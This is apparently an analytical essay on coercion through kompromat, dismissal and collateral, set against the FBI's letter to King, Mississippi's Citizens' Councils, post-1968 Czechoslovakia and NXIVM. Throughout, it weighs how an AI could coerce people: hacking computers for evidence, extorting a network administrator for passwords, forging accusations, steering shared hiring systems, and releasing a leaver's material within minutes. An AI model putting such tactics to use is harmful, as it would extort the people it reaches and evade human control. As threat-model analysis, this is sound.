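Blackmail would be harder if somebody published all the files at once. Politicians with secrets have an obvious reason to prevent this, but even their untainted rivals may not demand it. Nalepa and Sonin (2020) explain why in *How Does Kompromat Affect Politics?* They were considering the new democracies of eastern Europe, where former secret policemen knew which opposition politicians had once been informers.

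Nalepa and Sonin first had to answer the usual doubt about whether threats work. A blackmailer who would lose something by publishing has no reason to do it after the politician refuses, and one who would enjoy publishing has no reason to hold back even if the politician gives in. A politician who thinks one step ahead should therefore refuse in either case. Nalepa and Sonin solve this problem by assuming that the blackmailer cares about policy. If he publishes, voters remove the politician, and he might prefer the replacement's views. If the politician already does what he wants, he has no reason to take that chance.

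In the model, an incumbent with no secrets faces a challenger who may have one. Voters do not know whether the challenger is a moderate or an extremist. A challenger with a secret will adopt the extreme policy the blackmailer wants, whatever his own views. Before the election, the incumbent can open the files, which forces out any challenger with a secret.

Suppose the typical voter is at 0 on a political scale, the incumbent is at 5, a moderate challenger is at −2 and an extreme one is at −8. There is a 60% chance that the challenger is a moderate and a 40% chance that he has a secret. If the incumbent opens the files, voters know that the challenger is clean and expect his policy to be 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 from their own position. The incumbent is 5 away, so the challenger wins. If the files stay closed, voters can expect a moderate policy only from a moderate with no secret, and the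 chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The expected distance rises to 0.36 × 2 + 0.64 × 8 = 5.84, and the incumbent wins.

So she keeps the files closed, even though they contain nothing about her. Voters would have been better off if she had opened them. This result depends on the numbers. If voters preferred her even to a clean challenger, she could open the files safely. But the result suggests that people with no secrets won't necessarily help to end blackmail. A manager competing with colleagues for promotion might likewise be content to leave them under suspicion.

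### The FBI's letter to King

On 18 November 1964 J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, told journalists that Martin Luther King was the "most notorious liar in the country". Democracy Now!'s *The FBI vs. Martin Luther King* (2014) describes how the bureau also sent King an anonymous letter threatening to expose his extramarital affairs, together with recordings from its surveillance of his hotel rooms.

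William Sullivan, one of Hoover's deputies, probably wrote the letter. He posed as a disappointed activist, according to The Independent's *'There is but one way out for you'*, and sent an agent to Miami to mail the package to Atlanta, according to Snopes' *Did the FBI Send MLK a Letter Telling Him To Kill Himself?* The writer told King that he had only one thing left to do and gave him 34 days to do it, without saying what it was. King and his colleagues took it to mean suicide, although the writer may only have wanted him to give up his leadership.

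The letter was badly designed for coercion. Suicide would have been worse for King than any exposure, and he could only guess what else would count as complying. Because the sender was anonymous, King couldn't ask what would satisfy him or get any assurance that he would stay silent. The package also went unopened until January 1965, when King's wife, Coretta Scott King, found the tape. By then the deadline had passed and King had accepted the Nobel Peace Prize.

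King listened to the recording with several close colleagues, and they concluded that it came from the FBI. The episode distressed him badly, but a blackmailer needs an isolated victim, and King's colleagues already knew about the recording. Within weeks he was leading the voting rights campaign in Selma, Alabama.

The FBI also needed someone to publish the material. Its officials offered reporters and editors damaging stories about King's private life, but they did not print them. Newspapers then seldom wrote about the affairs of public figures. The bureau also wanted to hide its role, and any editor who ran the story would have had to wonder who had bugged a hotel bedroom.

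The FBI had thousands of armed agents, but they were of little use against King because the bureau had no crime to charge him with. This is only one case, and we know about it largely because a Senate committee investigated the bureau in the 1970s. A politician who quietly gave in to Hoover would have left much less evidence. Hoover ran the bureau and its predecessor from 1924 until he died in 1972, and many people in Washington believed that his files helped him keep his job.

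### Evidence of crimes and evidence of affairs

Kuchma's files contained evidence of crimes, which can hurt someone only if prosecutors and courts act on it. For the FBI's evidence of King's affairs to hurt him, other people had to hear about it and turn against him. Kouri's bribe was both a crime and a disgrace, and the disgrace brought down the government before any court had ruled.

An AI that broke into enough computers would find both. It could pass evidence of a crime to the police, as the KGB could have done with the British clerk John Vassall. The target would be reluctant to report the blackmail because the police would ask what it was about.

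An AI would not have Kuchma's power to call off a prosecution. Kuchma could promise an embezzler that he would stay free and could go on embezzling, but an AI could promise only its own silence, which wouldn't help if an auditor found the missing money. And where the courts are not independent, evidence is of little use to anyone without the ruler's support. Choy quotes a Russian general who led a regional anti-crime unit in the 1990s as saying that his officers had all the information they needed for a massive attack on organised crime, but that the gangs had protection from above.

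An AI could use shame as leverage without a state. It wouldn't need the editors who turned the FBI away, since it could send a recording directly to the target's wife, employer and neighbours. They might not care, however. Hübert and Little cite political scientist Alena Ledeneva's work on Russian elections in the 1990s, when candidates published so much compromising material that voters eventually ignored all but the most scandalous. A wife probably wouldn't get used to such material in the same way. Shame would therefore probably work best on people who fear the reaction of someone close to them, and worst on politicians in a country where people already assume that politicians are corrupt.

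An AI could also use shame to obtain evidence of a crime. If a network administrator gave it a password to hide an affair, it could threaten to report him for doing so. But if it did report him, his employer would learn that somebody had the password and would change it.

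## Loss of work as punishment: Mississippi in the 1950s and Czechoslovakia after 1968

Threats to people's jobs can work where blackmail can't, because most people need a wage and many have no secret worth paying to hide. In Mississippi in the 1950s and in Czechoslovakia after 1968, people who opposed the existing order lost their jobs, their credit or their children's places at university. The Czechoslovak state could do this because it employed nearly everyone. In Mississippi, private citizens did it, so their campaign is closer to what an AI without police could attempt.

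### The Yazoo City petition

In May 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not run separate public schools for Black and white children. Two months later a group of white businessmen and officials in Indianola, Mississippi, founded the first Citizens' Council to resist the ruling. The Councils avoided the Ku Klux Klan's robes and reputation. In a 1956 article excerpted in Facing History & Ourselves' *The White Citizens Councils*, the journalist David Halberstam compared Council members to those of a civic luncheon club.

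*The Deep South Says ‘Never’* (2013), the Saturday Evening Post's look back at its 1957 reporting, quotes a member of the Councils on their method. He said that white people controlled the money in his county, and that the Council meant to make it hard for any Black supporter of desegregation to find a job, get credit or renew a mortgage.

In the summer of 1955 the NAACP, the country's main civil rights organisation, helped Black parents in five Mississippi cities petition to have their children admitted to white schools. The first petition reached the Vicksburg school board in July. The board consulted the state's attorney general and announced that it would not consider the matter further. Southern School News' *Historic Vicksburg First City in Mississippi To Get Petition* (1955) reports that a newspaper printed the signers' names, and that a Baptist pastor on the list then said somebody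 had forged his signature.

In Yazoo City, 53 Black residents signed their names to a document addressed to the school board, so the Council didn't have to discover any secrets. In August it bought a full page in the local weekly newspaper and printed the list of signers.

Many people took part in punishing the signers. Council members fired those who worked for them and persuaded other white employers to do the same. The president of a local bank called his customers on the list and told them to withdraw their money. James Wright, a plumber, lost his white customers. A wholesaler refused to sell him supplies, and his grocer told him that a loaf of bread would now cost a dollar. He soon left for Detroit. *On July 11,1954, the first White Citizens Council organized in Indianola, Mississippi* quotes these details from the historian Charles Bolton.

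Fifty-one of the 53 signers withdrew their names, according to Halberstam and Roy Wilkins, who led the NAACP. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal charity, says all 53 did. The town's NAACP branch had 200 members before the petition and fell apart after it. According to Wilkins, one of the two who did not withdraw could find no work in town and lived by helping his wife sell cosmetics by mail order.

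The Council denied having used economic force. It said it had only provided information and that public feeling was responsible for the rest, according to the excerpt from Halberstam's article in Eschaton's *White Citizens Councils* (2010). The denial was false, since Council members had dismissed people themselves. An employer acting alone loses a good worker and achieves little by dismissing her, because she can work for somebody else. But every white employer, banker and wholesaler learned from the advertisement whom to refuse, and each knew that the others had read it.

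Some people who complied were still punished. Wilkins described a Black grocer whose wholesalers stopped supplying him and whose banker told him to collect his money. He took his name off the petition, but the boycott continued and he left town. In the notation used for blackmail, q, the chance of suffering harm even after complying, was high. The signers withdrew anyway, probably because C, the loss from complying, was close to zero. The school boards did not intend to act on the petitions, so a signer gave up very little by withdrawing and might get his job back.

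The Council also had less need than a blackmailer to keep its promises, because it wanted to frighten people who hadn't yet signed anything. Ruining a grocer served that purpose whether or not he had given in. The petitioners in the other four cities withdrew too. In Elloree, a small town in South Carolina, 17 Black parents lost their jobs or their farms within two weeks of signing a similar petition.

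### People the Councils could not dismiss

The Councils also pressured white people who disagreed with them. In one Mississippi city, according to Halberstam, two doctors learned that their white patients would be barred from a new hospital unless the doctors stopped bringing Black patients to its segregated wing. This resembles Basu's model of the landlord, the labourer and the merchant, because access to the hospital was used to press the doctors into harming their Black patients.

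Very few people in Mississippi were safe from economic coercion. One exception was Oscar Carr, a white opponent of segregation, who said, "I cannot be economically coerced." He said he could speak freely because he owned a plantation and chaired a bank.

An outside employer protected people less than wealth did. The father of Ed King, a white civil rights activist from Vicksburg, was an engineer for the federal government, so the Council could not get him dismissed. It spread hints about the family instead. People stopped speaking to King's mother at church and steered their shopping trolleys away from her. His parents left the state, although they were segregationists themselves.

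Amzie Moore, a Black activist, stayed in Cleveland, Mississippi. He ran a service station with a café, and local whites retaliated against the business when he refused to put up a "colored only" sign, according to SNCC Digital Gateway's *Amzie Moore*. But he also worked for the US Postal Service from 1935 to 1968, according to Historical Marker Database's *Amzie Moore*, and nobody in Cleveland could stop that wage. In the early 1960s Moore helped bring student organisers into the state to register Black voters, so failing to control this one income may have hurt the Council considerably.

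### A bank in Memphis

The Councils' opponents tried to replace the credit that white banks refused. The idea came from T. R. M. Howard, a doctor and civil rights leader in the all-Black town of Mound Bayou. The NAACP asked organisations across the country to deposit money in the Black-owned Tri-State Bank of Memphis, which could then lend to people the Councils had cut off. AIER, an American free-market research institute, lists a large Black insurance company, the sleeping-car porters' union and the African Methodist Episcopal Church among the depositors.

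The fund helped some people, including a farmer named Sylvester Bowens, who wrote to thank its organisers. In February 1955 a senior NAACP official said that complaints of economic pressure had suddenly stopped. But he was judging his own organisation's scheme, and the reprisals in Yazoo City began six months later. Howard compared carrying on with the petitions to shooting at a bear with a cap pistol, and his organisation gave up on them.

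The fund could counter only one kind of punishment, the denial of credit. It lent at market rates and only on sound collateral, as Southern School News' *Mississippi* (1955) reported. A farmer with land could borrow to plant a crop, but a dismissed cook had no collateral and no wage to repay a loan, and a plumber needed customers more than credit. The bank was also small. It had opened in 1946 with $240,000 in assets, according to Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Tri-State Bank*, while white banks held the mortgages and loans of Black households all over Mississippi.

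Rust College, a Black institution in northern Mississippi, hired Black teachers whom white school boards had dismissed for their politics, according to the Mississippi Secretary of State's *A Bicentennial History of Mississippi*. These jobs came closer to replacing what the teachers had lost, but one college could hire only so many people.

### The killings of 1955

Council leaders told their members to avoid violence. Judge Tom Brady, whose writing had inspired the movement, told a meeting near Vicksburg in July 1955, "We will fail with bullets and bricks." The people the Councils threatened still had good reason to fear being shot.

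On 7 May 1955 someone shot dead the Reverend George Lee, who had been urging Black residents of Belzoni to register to vote. On 13 August Lamar Smith, who was doing similar work in Brookhaven, was shot dead on the courthouse lawn. Dozens of people saw the shooting, but nobody would testify and nobody stood trial. Two weeks later white men murdered Emmett Till, a 14-year-old visitor from Chicago. An all-white jury acquitted them, and they later confessed to a magazine. The Chicago Defender, in an article reproduced by Black Quotidian, noted that Mississippi had no lynchings between 1951 and May 1955.

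White witnesses had reasons to keep quiet too. Tex Sample, who heard a friend say that Smith deserved to die, wanted to speak out. His family warned him that he wouldn't be able to stay in the area if he did, according to the Mississippi Free Press.

Gus Courts, a Black grocer in Belzoni, faced both kinds of threat. A Council member told him to take his name off the voting register or lose his shop. Courts refused, and when his rent went up he moved the shop to another building. Economic pressure alone did not drive him out, but later in 1955 someone fired into the shop and wounded him, and he left for Chicago.

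Yazoo City is therefore hard to treat as a case of obedience without force. Smith and Till were murdered in the month the Council published its list, and every signer could see that the killers of Black people went free. Still, the economic losses probably explain most of the withdrawals, because they were immediate and almost certain, while any one signer's chance of being shot was small. The lack of legal protection may have mattered more than the murders. An employer could fire a signer and say why, a sheriff would carry out an eviction, and no local court was likely to help.

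Segregationists also used the law directly. A new Mississippi statute set a penalty of up to six months in jail for white parents and teachers if white children attended school with Black children. In 1956 courts in six southern states, including Alabama and Louisiana, ordered the NAACP to hand over its membership lists. According to the Civil Rights Movement Archive, NAACP officers knew that this would expose members to economic retaliation because state governments worked closely with the Councils.

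*Intimidation Reprisal and Violence in the South's Racial Crisis*, by the American Friends Service Committee, National Council of Churches and Southern Regional Council, lists 530 incidents in 11 southern states between 1955 and 1958. At least 210 were cases of intimidation, such as cross burnings and threatening telephone calls. The list uses only press reports, so it probably misses most dismissals, which seldom made the news.

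Yazoo City did not fully integrate its schools until January 1970, after the Supreme Court had ordered Mississippi's districts to stop delaying. White residents still controlled most of the town's jobs and credit, but a federal court could enforce its orders against a school board, and the Council could not dismiss federal judges.

### Screening the Communist Party

Czechoslovakia's rulers were backed by armed force before the dismissals began. In August 1968 Soviet-led armies invaded to end the Prague Spring, a programme of liberal reforms under the Communist leader Alexander Dubček. Gustáv Husák replaced him the following April. On the first anniversary of the invasion, soldiers, police and party militia broke up demonstrations and killed several people. The next day the authorities issued an emergency decree that allowed the police to detain people for up to three weeks, employers to dismiss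 workers on political grounds, and universities to expel students.

In 1970 the party recalled every member's card. To get a new one, a member had to appear before a committee and explain what he had done in 1968. The committees usually asked whether he accepted that the invasion had been fraternal assistance, and most people knew what they had to say. The committees expelled about 67,000 of some 1.5 million members and struck another 260,000 from the rolls, a milder penalty. Together that was more than one member in five. Many others had already resigned.

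People who lost their Communist Party card often lost their profession too. Dismissals were especially common in universities, journalism and research, though there is no agreed count. In 1975 Czechoslovak historians sent an international congress a list of 145 colleagues who had lost their posts or could no longer publish. Former professors and editors became stokers, window cleaners and night watchmen.

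Milan Šimečka, a philosopher in Bratislava, lost his university post and worked as a labourer. In *The Restoration of Order*, written in the 1970s and circulated in secret, he called the method "civilised violence". Officials rarely had to beat anyone, because a person who lost his position with the state had nowhere else to apply. On Šimečka's account, the screenings of party members tested their willingness to submit more than their beliefs. Members who said they welcomed the invasion humiliated themselves in front of colleagues who had done the same.

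Well over 200,000 party members served on the committees, or more than one for every eight people they questioned. These members had gone through the screening first, so each had a position to protect. An AI could ask 1.5 million people the same question in an afternoon, but it would still need managers willing to act on the answers.

The state also punished children. Selective secondary schools and universities considered parents' political records, and many children of expelled party members could not get in. A man willing to shovel coal for his beliefs might still hesitate to choose the same life for his daughter. This also let the state keep its leverage over people who had already lost their own careers.

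It needed that leverage because dismissal is hard to use twice against the same person. Someone already working in a boiler room had much less to lose by committing another political offence, and many of those who later joined the opposition had been expelled from the party in 1970.

### Havel's greengrocer and Charter 77

The greengrocer who inspired Basu's model of the king comes from *The Power of the Powerless*, a 1978 essay by Václav Havel, a playwright whose plays theatres could no longer stage. The enterprise's head office sends the greengrocer a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" along with the onions and carrots, and he puts it in the window because everyone does. If he stopped, Havel writes, he would lose his post as manager and be moved to the warehouse at lower pay. He would have no hope of a holiday in Bulgaria, and his children might not get into higher education.

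None of these penalties requires police. Customers hardly notice the greengrocer's sign, but hundreds of similar signs around the town remind everyone what people are expected to do. By displaying his, he helps put pressure on his neighbours. Havel thought a refusal was dangerous to the government because it would show others that refusing was possible.

In January 1977 about 240 people published Charter 77, which asked the government to respect human rights agreements it had signed. The charter complained that tens of thousands of citizens could not work in their own fields because of their opinions, and that many young people could not study because of their parents' views.

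Charter 77 signatories who still had professional jobs generally lost them. The authorities also cut off signatories' telephones and took away their driving licences. Meanwhile, newspapers attacked the Charter without printing it. Thousands of actors, musicians and writers signed a declaration of loyalty condemning the Charter, which most of them had never had the chance to read.

By 1989 about 1,900 people had signed the Charter, roughly one in 8,000 Czechoslovaks. Many of those who did not sign were not obeying a threat, since they had never seen the text or did not want to join any political group. Tens of thousands of Soviet soldiers also remained in the country.

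Losing a job often did not silence those who signed the Charter. The philosopher Jan Patočka, one of its first spokesmen, died in March 1977 after long police interrogations. Havel spent several months of that year in custody, and in 1979 a court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison for his work with a committee that defended people the state had unjustly prosecuted. The police beat some signatories and pressed others to emigrate. Employers and school admissions offices could keep most of the population quiet, but the government used the police against the small group who accepted boiler-room jobs rather than comply.

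In November 1989 police beat students at a march in Prague. Ten days later millions of people stopped work for two hours in a general strike. An employer can dismiss one engineer as a warning to others, but the state could not dismiss millions of people and still run the country. By the end of the year Havel was president. The strikers also knew that the governments of Poland, Hungary and East Germany had given way and that the Soviet Union had not intervened, so they had less to fear than in 1977.

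### When being unemployed was a crime

A person who had lost his job might have tried to live on savings, translations done under a friend's name or his wife's income. Communist states prevented much of this with laws against "parasitism". Czechoslovakia's criminal code allowed courts to imprison people who persistently avoided honest work and lived by improper means. Citizens carried identity booklets with an employer's stamp, so a policeman could check in the street whether someone had a job.

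In the Soviet Union, a 1961 decree let courts send "parasites" to remote regions for two to five years of compulsory work. A Leningrad court sentenced the poet Joseph Brodsky to the full five years in 1964, although he had earned money from translations. He served about 18 months. Later, Jews who applied to emigrate often lost their jobs and then risked prosecution for being unemployed.

A manager could dismiss someone for political reasons, other managers could refuse to hire him, and under these laws the police could then arrest him for being idle. He could avoid arrest by taking whatever work the state offered, which is why so many Czechoslovak intellectuals stoked boilers.

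Authorities in the American South could use vagrancy laws in a similar way. The American Friends Service Committee and its partners record that in 1958 police in Birmingham, Alabama, arrested three Black ministers from Montgomery for vagrancy after they visited a fellow civil rights leader. The ministers had jobs, and the police questioned them and released them without charge.

A state that controlled every wage still used parasitism laws against people who had found other ways to support themselves, so losing a wage was probably not enough to make people obey. An AI could perhaps find and block some of their other income, but it could not arrest someone whose relatives fed him.

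### Employers who tell people how to vote

The historical cases aren't enough to estimate reliably how often such threats occur, because nobody surveyed a representative sample of the people involved. Political scientists have run such surveys for recent elections.

Timothy Frye, Ora John Reuter and David Szakonyi surveyed about 900 Russian firms and a separate sample of workers around the time of the December 2011 parliamentary election. In *Political Machines at Work* (2014), they report that just under a quarter of employers had tried in some way to influence their employees' participation in the election. That figure includes mild measures, such as encouraging people to turn out, so the share who made threats was smaller. Managers may also have hidden what they did.

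Pressure was more common in firms that depended on state money, in industries whose assets could not be moved, and where workers would have had trouble finding another job. A mine owner can't take his mine to another country, so officials can threaten him, and his miners may have no other employer nearby. The governing party gained leverage over workers largely by putting pressure on their bosses.

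In a later article, Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi used survey experiments in Russia and Venezuela to ask people how they would respond to a request to vote, varying at random who made it. Respondents were more willing to turn out for an employer than for a party activist. This is evidence that a boss's request carries more weight, but people were describing what they would do in an imagined situation. Turnout is also a small demand and easy to check, while a secret ballot makes it harder to know how someone voted.

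Isabela Mares and Lauren Young studied rural Hungary and Romania for *Conditionality and Coercion* (2019). Hungarian mayors helped decide who got places on public works schemes, which in some villages were the only paid work available to poor people. A mayor, or someone acting for him, could threaten to take away the place of anyone who didn't vote as he wanted. Mares and Young also describe moneylenders pressuring people who owed them money.

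People may be afraid to admit that this has happened to them, so Mares and Young used list experiments. In these, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and ask each person how many statements on a list are true, but not which ones. One group's list has only harmless statements about the election campaign, such as having seen a poster. The other group's list has the same statements plus one about a threat. If the first group's average is 1.50 and the second group's is 1.57, the difference implies that about 7% of people received the threat.

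The method protects respondents but makes the estimate less precise. With 900 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 0.8), the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, so the true figure in this example could be anywhere from almost nothing to 14%. Mares and Young's results suggest that a minority of voters in the places they studied were pressured, but don't show how many of those voters did as they were told.

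They also argue that some voters approve of such threats. People who resent neighbours for living on benefits may like a mayor who is hard on those neighbours. Some people likewise approved of what the white employers of Yazoo City did. Alabama had a close parallel to the Hungarian schemes. In 1957 a state senator there said that big landowners were getting welfare payments for unmarried Black mothers and threatening to have the payments stopped unless the mothers' families kept working on the land.

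### What control over livelihoods requires

The harm from losing a job depends mainly on what work the person can find next. A woman who earns 2,000 a month loses 4,000 if she is dismissed and finds similar work in two months. If the only work left to her pays half as much and she has ten years until retirement, she loses 120,000. With the earlier figures for p and q, 60% and 10%, the threat is worth 2,000 to the coercer in the first case and 60,000 in the second. In the first case she would refuse a demand that cost her 10,000, and in the second she would accept it.

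When there are many employers, a boycott of a worker works only if nearly all of them take part. Suppose a town has 50 firms that could hire a dismissed worker, and each independently has a 95% chance of joining the boycott. The chance that all 50 turn her away is only about 8%. To raise it to 90%, each firm's chance of joining would have to be about 99.8%. A single employer doesn't have this problem, which is one reason the Czechoslovak state could use dismissal much more easily than a private group could.

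The Citizens' Councils made employers' decisions depend on one another. A shopkeeper who kept serving a petition signer risked a boycott himself, and everybody would know what he had done, though most shopkeepers also wanted to keep the schools segregated. Czechoslovak managers feared for their own posts, and Russian mine owners feared officials. An AI would need to give employers a comparable reason to cooperate. This would be easier if many firms used the same system to hire or pay people, since the AI could then act for all of them without asking. Some companies already let software suspend workers.

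The obvious defence against this kind of punishment is to leave. James Wright moved to Detroit and Gus Courts to Chicago, where no Mississippi Council could threaten their income. Czechoslovaks could leave fairly easily for about a year after the invasion, and tens of thousands did. In October 1969 the government closed the border to most travel to the West, a few months before the party began its screenings.

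Whether leaving defeats a coercer depends on what the coercer wants. The Citizens' Councils wanted petitioners to be silent or gone, so a plumber's move to Detroit served their purpose. A coercer who needs someone's work loses it when that person leaves, and may also lose it by carrying out the threat. If an AI had a network administrator dismissed for refusing to hand over a password, his employer would close his account that day, and the AI would have to start again with his replacement.

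## NXIVM: a private group that ruled by holding secrets

From late 2015 to the spring of 2017, women in a secret society that Keith Raniere had created worked without pay, ate very little and in some cases had sex with him, because they feared that the group would release damaging material they had handed over themselves. Raniere had no police and controlled few people's wages. This is probably the closest human case to an AI coercing people through blackmail without police.

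Raniere began selling self-improvement workshops near Albany, New York, in 1998, and his company later took the name NXIVM (pronounced "nexium"). *The 'sex Cult' That Preached Empowerment* (Grigoriadis, 2018) reports that about 17,000 people took its courses, though perhaps only hundreds committed themselves for life. An estimated 150 women joined the secret society, known as DOS. Prosecutors put the number at more than fifty, according to Good Morning America's *Founder of secretive group NXIVM arrested, charged with sex trafficking*. Nobody seems to have counted the women who were approached and refused.

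### How the group obtained its secrets

The approach usually came from another woman in NXIVM, often a friend or someone the recruit admired. She said she had a life-changing opportunity but could not explain it until the recruit gave her "collateral" as a guarantee of silence. *Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Arrest Warrant* (Lever, 2018) gives the FBI's account of what followed. After handing over collateral, the recruit learned that DOS was a women-only society and that joining required more. Later she found out that she owed more every month. Most women kept giving it, partly because they feared the group would release what it already had.

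Collateral included explicit photographs, rights to property, and letters accusing relatives or friends of serious wrongdoing. The accusations could be false, and recruiters sometimes suggested lies to make them more damaging.

The false letters gave the group leverage over women who had nothing to hide. Even a pensioner with no secrets could be blackmailed after writing and signing a letter that falsely accused her son of a crime. An AI could forge such a letter, but she could disown a forgery more easily than a letter she had written. To get her to write one, the AI would first have to win her trust.

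### Recruits who recruited others

DOS was a pyramid with Raniere at the top. The women directly under him recruited others, who were expected to find recruits of their own. The group called the recruiters "masters" and the recruits "slaves". New recruits did not learn that a man ran DOS.

*United States v. Raniere* (2022), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes one chain of recruitment, in which the actress Allison Mack recruited two women, whom the court calls Nicole and India, and India recruited a woman it calls Jay. Mack was under threat herself. Grigoriadis writes that Mack's collateral included a contract giving Raniere her home and any future children if she broke her commitment to him.

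Recruiters also told the women below them that a woman's failure could get her recruiter punished, so a woman who disobeyed might hurt a friend as well as herself. This arrangement spared Raniere most of the supervision, because he gave orders to a few women, who watched, instructed and threatened the rest.

Recruitment in DOS resembles the last step of the claim about AI, in which people who have given in put pressure on others. The Stasi found that frightened informers often made poor helpers, but recruiters in DOS also gained from their position. Each recruit normally owed her recruiter about an hour of work a week, such as cleaning or buying groceries. Lauren Salzman, one of the women directly under Raniere, testified that he expected each senior recruiter to eventually receive about 40 hours of work a week. A woman with six recruits, each with six more, would have 42 women below her,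 so an hour from each would be enough to reach that total.

Some women gave far more than an hour. Lever describes one whose recruiter told her to review up to 95 dense articles by Raniere, each taking hours. She also stayed awake for 23 hours to transcribe interviews. On Raniere's orders, she set up a false social media profile to befriend someone the community had shunned and gather information on them. Setting up the profile was a precise task given to a particular person, which is the kind of help an AI would need.

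The group also controlled women's daily lives. *Inside the secretive cult where women must give naked photos before being branded* (Meier, 2017), a New York Times report, describes drills in which women had 60 seconds to answer a text message. The messages could come at any hour, and women lost a lot of sleep. Recruiters put some women on very strict diets. Many women let the group brand them with a symbol, though not all of them knew it contained Raniere's initials. Some recruiters directed women to have sex with him, but Grigoriadis reports that most women in DOS were never sexually involved with him.

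These demands were much heavier than the KGB's, which a person could usually meet by keeping quiet. But DOS introduced them gradually. A woman who would have refused the whole list at the start had already given the group more to use against her by the time each new demand came.

### Trust, debt and lawsuits

The women had other reasons to obey. Salzman recruited Sarah Edmondson, who had belonged to NXIVM for about a decade and regarded Salzman as a confidante and mentor. NXIVM's courses had taught members that women were overemotional, broke promises and liked to play the victim, so a recruit who hesitated could be told that this proved she needed DOS. Some women also thought the discipline was good for them. One member told Grigoriadis that giving collateral had helped her grow.

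A woman who left could also lose her friends, her work and her hopes of advancement. Five days of classes could cost $5,000, and some members went into debt and took jobs with NXIVM to pay it off. Several DOS members lived near Raniere or travelled to see him often, and all of them had promised to keep the society secret, so they could not easily ask a friend outside it whether what was happening to them was normal. Those who had written accusations against their parents also feared that their families would not take them back.

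NXIVM had a record of suing people who left or criticised it. Barbara Bouchey, a former girlfriend of Raniere who left in 2009, was a party to 14 lawsuits involving the group and related entities. *NXIVM*, Lipson's report from the trial, describes another dispute that lasted 15 years and in which NXIVM used at least ten law firms. It ended in a settlement that required a former student to pay one dollar, though she had presumably spent far more defending herself. The threat of being sued depended on the state, because a lawsuit frightens people only if a court can make them pay.

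NXIVM also used some physical force. During the branding, other members held the woman down. Years before DOS existed, Raniere and his associates had confined a woman to a room for nearly two years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York's *NXIVM Leader Keith Raniere Sentenced to 120 Years in Prison*. They threatened to send her to Mexico without identity documents if she left. Most DOS recruits probably knew nothing about this, so it is unlikely to have scared them into obeying. Their accounts to investigators are mainly about the release of collateral.

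### What the courts decided

In June 2019, a federal jury convicted Raniere on every count, including sex trafficking, a forced labour conspiracy and racketeering. The jury found that the racketeering included extortion. The judge sentenced him to 120 years in prison.

The convictions did not require proof that anyone had threatened violence. Under the sex trafficking law, coercion includes threats of serious harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational. The harm must be serious enough to compel a reasonable person with the same background in the same circumstances. Nicole testified that she felt she had no choice, and that she understood her collateral would become public if she broke her commitment. The appeals court held that a jury could find coercion on this evidence.

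Raniere's lawyers argued that Nicole's work consisted of "isolated personal favors and kind gestures" and that she had agreed to it by joining. The court rejected both arguments in a separate order on the same day, also called *United States v. Raniere* (2022). Agreeing to join did not mean she had agreed to everything the group later made her do.

A demand backed by a threat is extortion even if nobody carries out the threat. At the trial, the defence had also pointed out that the group never released anyone's collateral. "Where's the extortion?" asked Raniere's lawyer, according to the Associated Press' *Self-help guru convicted in lurid sex-trafficking case* (2019). Raniere later told the judge, "I have never handled collateral," the Associated Press reported from a 2021 hearing. Even if true, this would show only that the women below him held the files.

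The defence had better evidence that fear was not the only motive. Jay had written Raniere a warm card after she was told to seduce him. She testified that she meant parts of it, because the courses had helped her, but that she also wanted to hide her plan to leave.

The verdict doesn't show how much of the women's obedience came from collateral, because a threat can be serious enough to count as coercion even if the victim also obeys out of trust and belief. The courts also didn't examine all of the roughly 150 women. In 2021 the judge, Nicholas Garaufis, ordered Raniere to pay about $3.46 million to 21 victims and to return all the collateral, according to Law & Crime's *NXIVM Sex Cult Leader Keith Raniere Must Pay Millions in Restitution*. He counted any lower-ranking member who had given collateral and done unpaid work for a recruiter as a victim of the forced labour conspiracy.

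Mack's case came closest to acknowledging that she was both one of Raniere's subjects and a coercer of others. *Sentencing Memorandum* (Garaufis, 2021) records that she admitted in her plea agreement to extorting two women and forcing them to work. Her three-year sentence reflected her help to prosecutors.

### How the secret got out

Edmondson went through the branding ceremony in March 2017. Her husband, Anthony Ames, was also a member, and they both decided to leave after he found out. In May he went to the Albany office to collect money he said NXIVM owed him, and secretly recorded himself telling another member that his wife had been branded and that this was criminal.

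In early June, Frank Parlato, a businessman in a legal fight with two of NXIVM's wealthy backers, began publishing posts about DOS on his website. Many NXIVM members learned from these posts that the society existed. Recruiters ordered women to delete their messages. One woman met another member late at night to talk about leaving, and they showed each other their phones to prove that neither was recording.

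The authorities gave the women little help at first. A state police investigator told Edmondson and two others that he would not pursue their complaint because they had consented. The state health department declined to investigate the doctor who did the branding. But members kept leaving, and Meier's report in October made the story national news. Hundreds of people left NXIVM after learning about the branding.

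The FBI began interviewing witnesses within weeks, and Raniere flew to Mexico. Mexican police found him in a villa in the spring of 2018, and he was soon in an American jail. Mack was then arrested in April. All five of Raniere's co-defendants pleaded guilty before the trial. In *United States v. Raniere* (2025), the appeals court upheld the refusal of his third request for a new trial.

So DOS had largely fallen apart before anyone was arrested. The prosecutions punished its leaders and made a revival unlikely, but they weren't the reason women began leaving in the spring and summer of 2017.

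### Why the threat stopped working

Collateral could silence only the people who had given it. Ames and Parlato had given DOS none, so the group could not use it to stop them from talking once they learned the secret.

The women also learned from what happened to those who left first. Nicole knew that others had left without, as far as she could tell, having their collateral released, so she began to think she could leave too. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that the threat is a bluff, and that if it is real, the group will release a leaver's material 80% of the time. Her own risk from leaving is then 40%. If one woman leaves and nothing comes out, the risk falls to about 13%, and after three such departures it is below 1%. This assumes that the group would act quickly and that she would hear about it. A group that waited a year could keep her uncertain for longer, and an AI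 that published the first leaver's material within minutes would raise her estimate of the risk.

The group kept its collateral in a shared online folder that the members it was threatening could access. Before leaving, Jay copied other members' collateral from the folder, hoping that this would deter the group from releasing hers. She gave the copies to a former boyfriend and told him not to open them.

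Releasing material also became less useful to the group and more dangerous. After June 2017 the threat no longer protected a secret, and publishing a woman's photographs would have given the police evidence of extortion. The women's letters had probably lost some of their force too, since readers would now know that DOS had demanded damaging accusations, including false ones. NXIVM apparently left the collateral alone and tried to use the law against people who spoke. Raniere and Clare Bronfman, one of the wealthy backers, arranged for a Mexican lawyer to send several former members letters telling them to stop. NXIVM also filed complaints with the Vancouver police against Edmondson and two other women.

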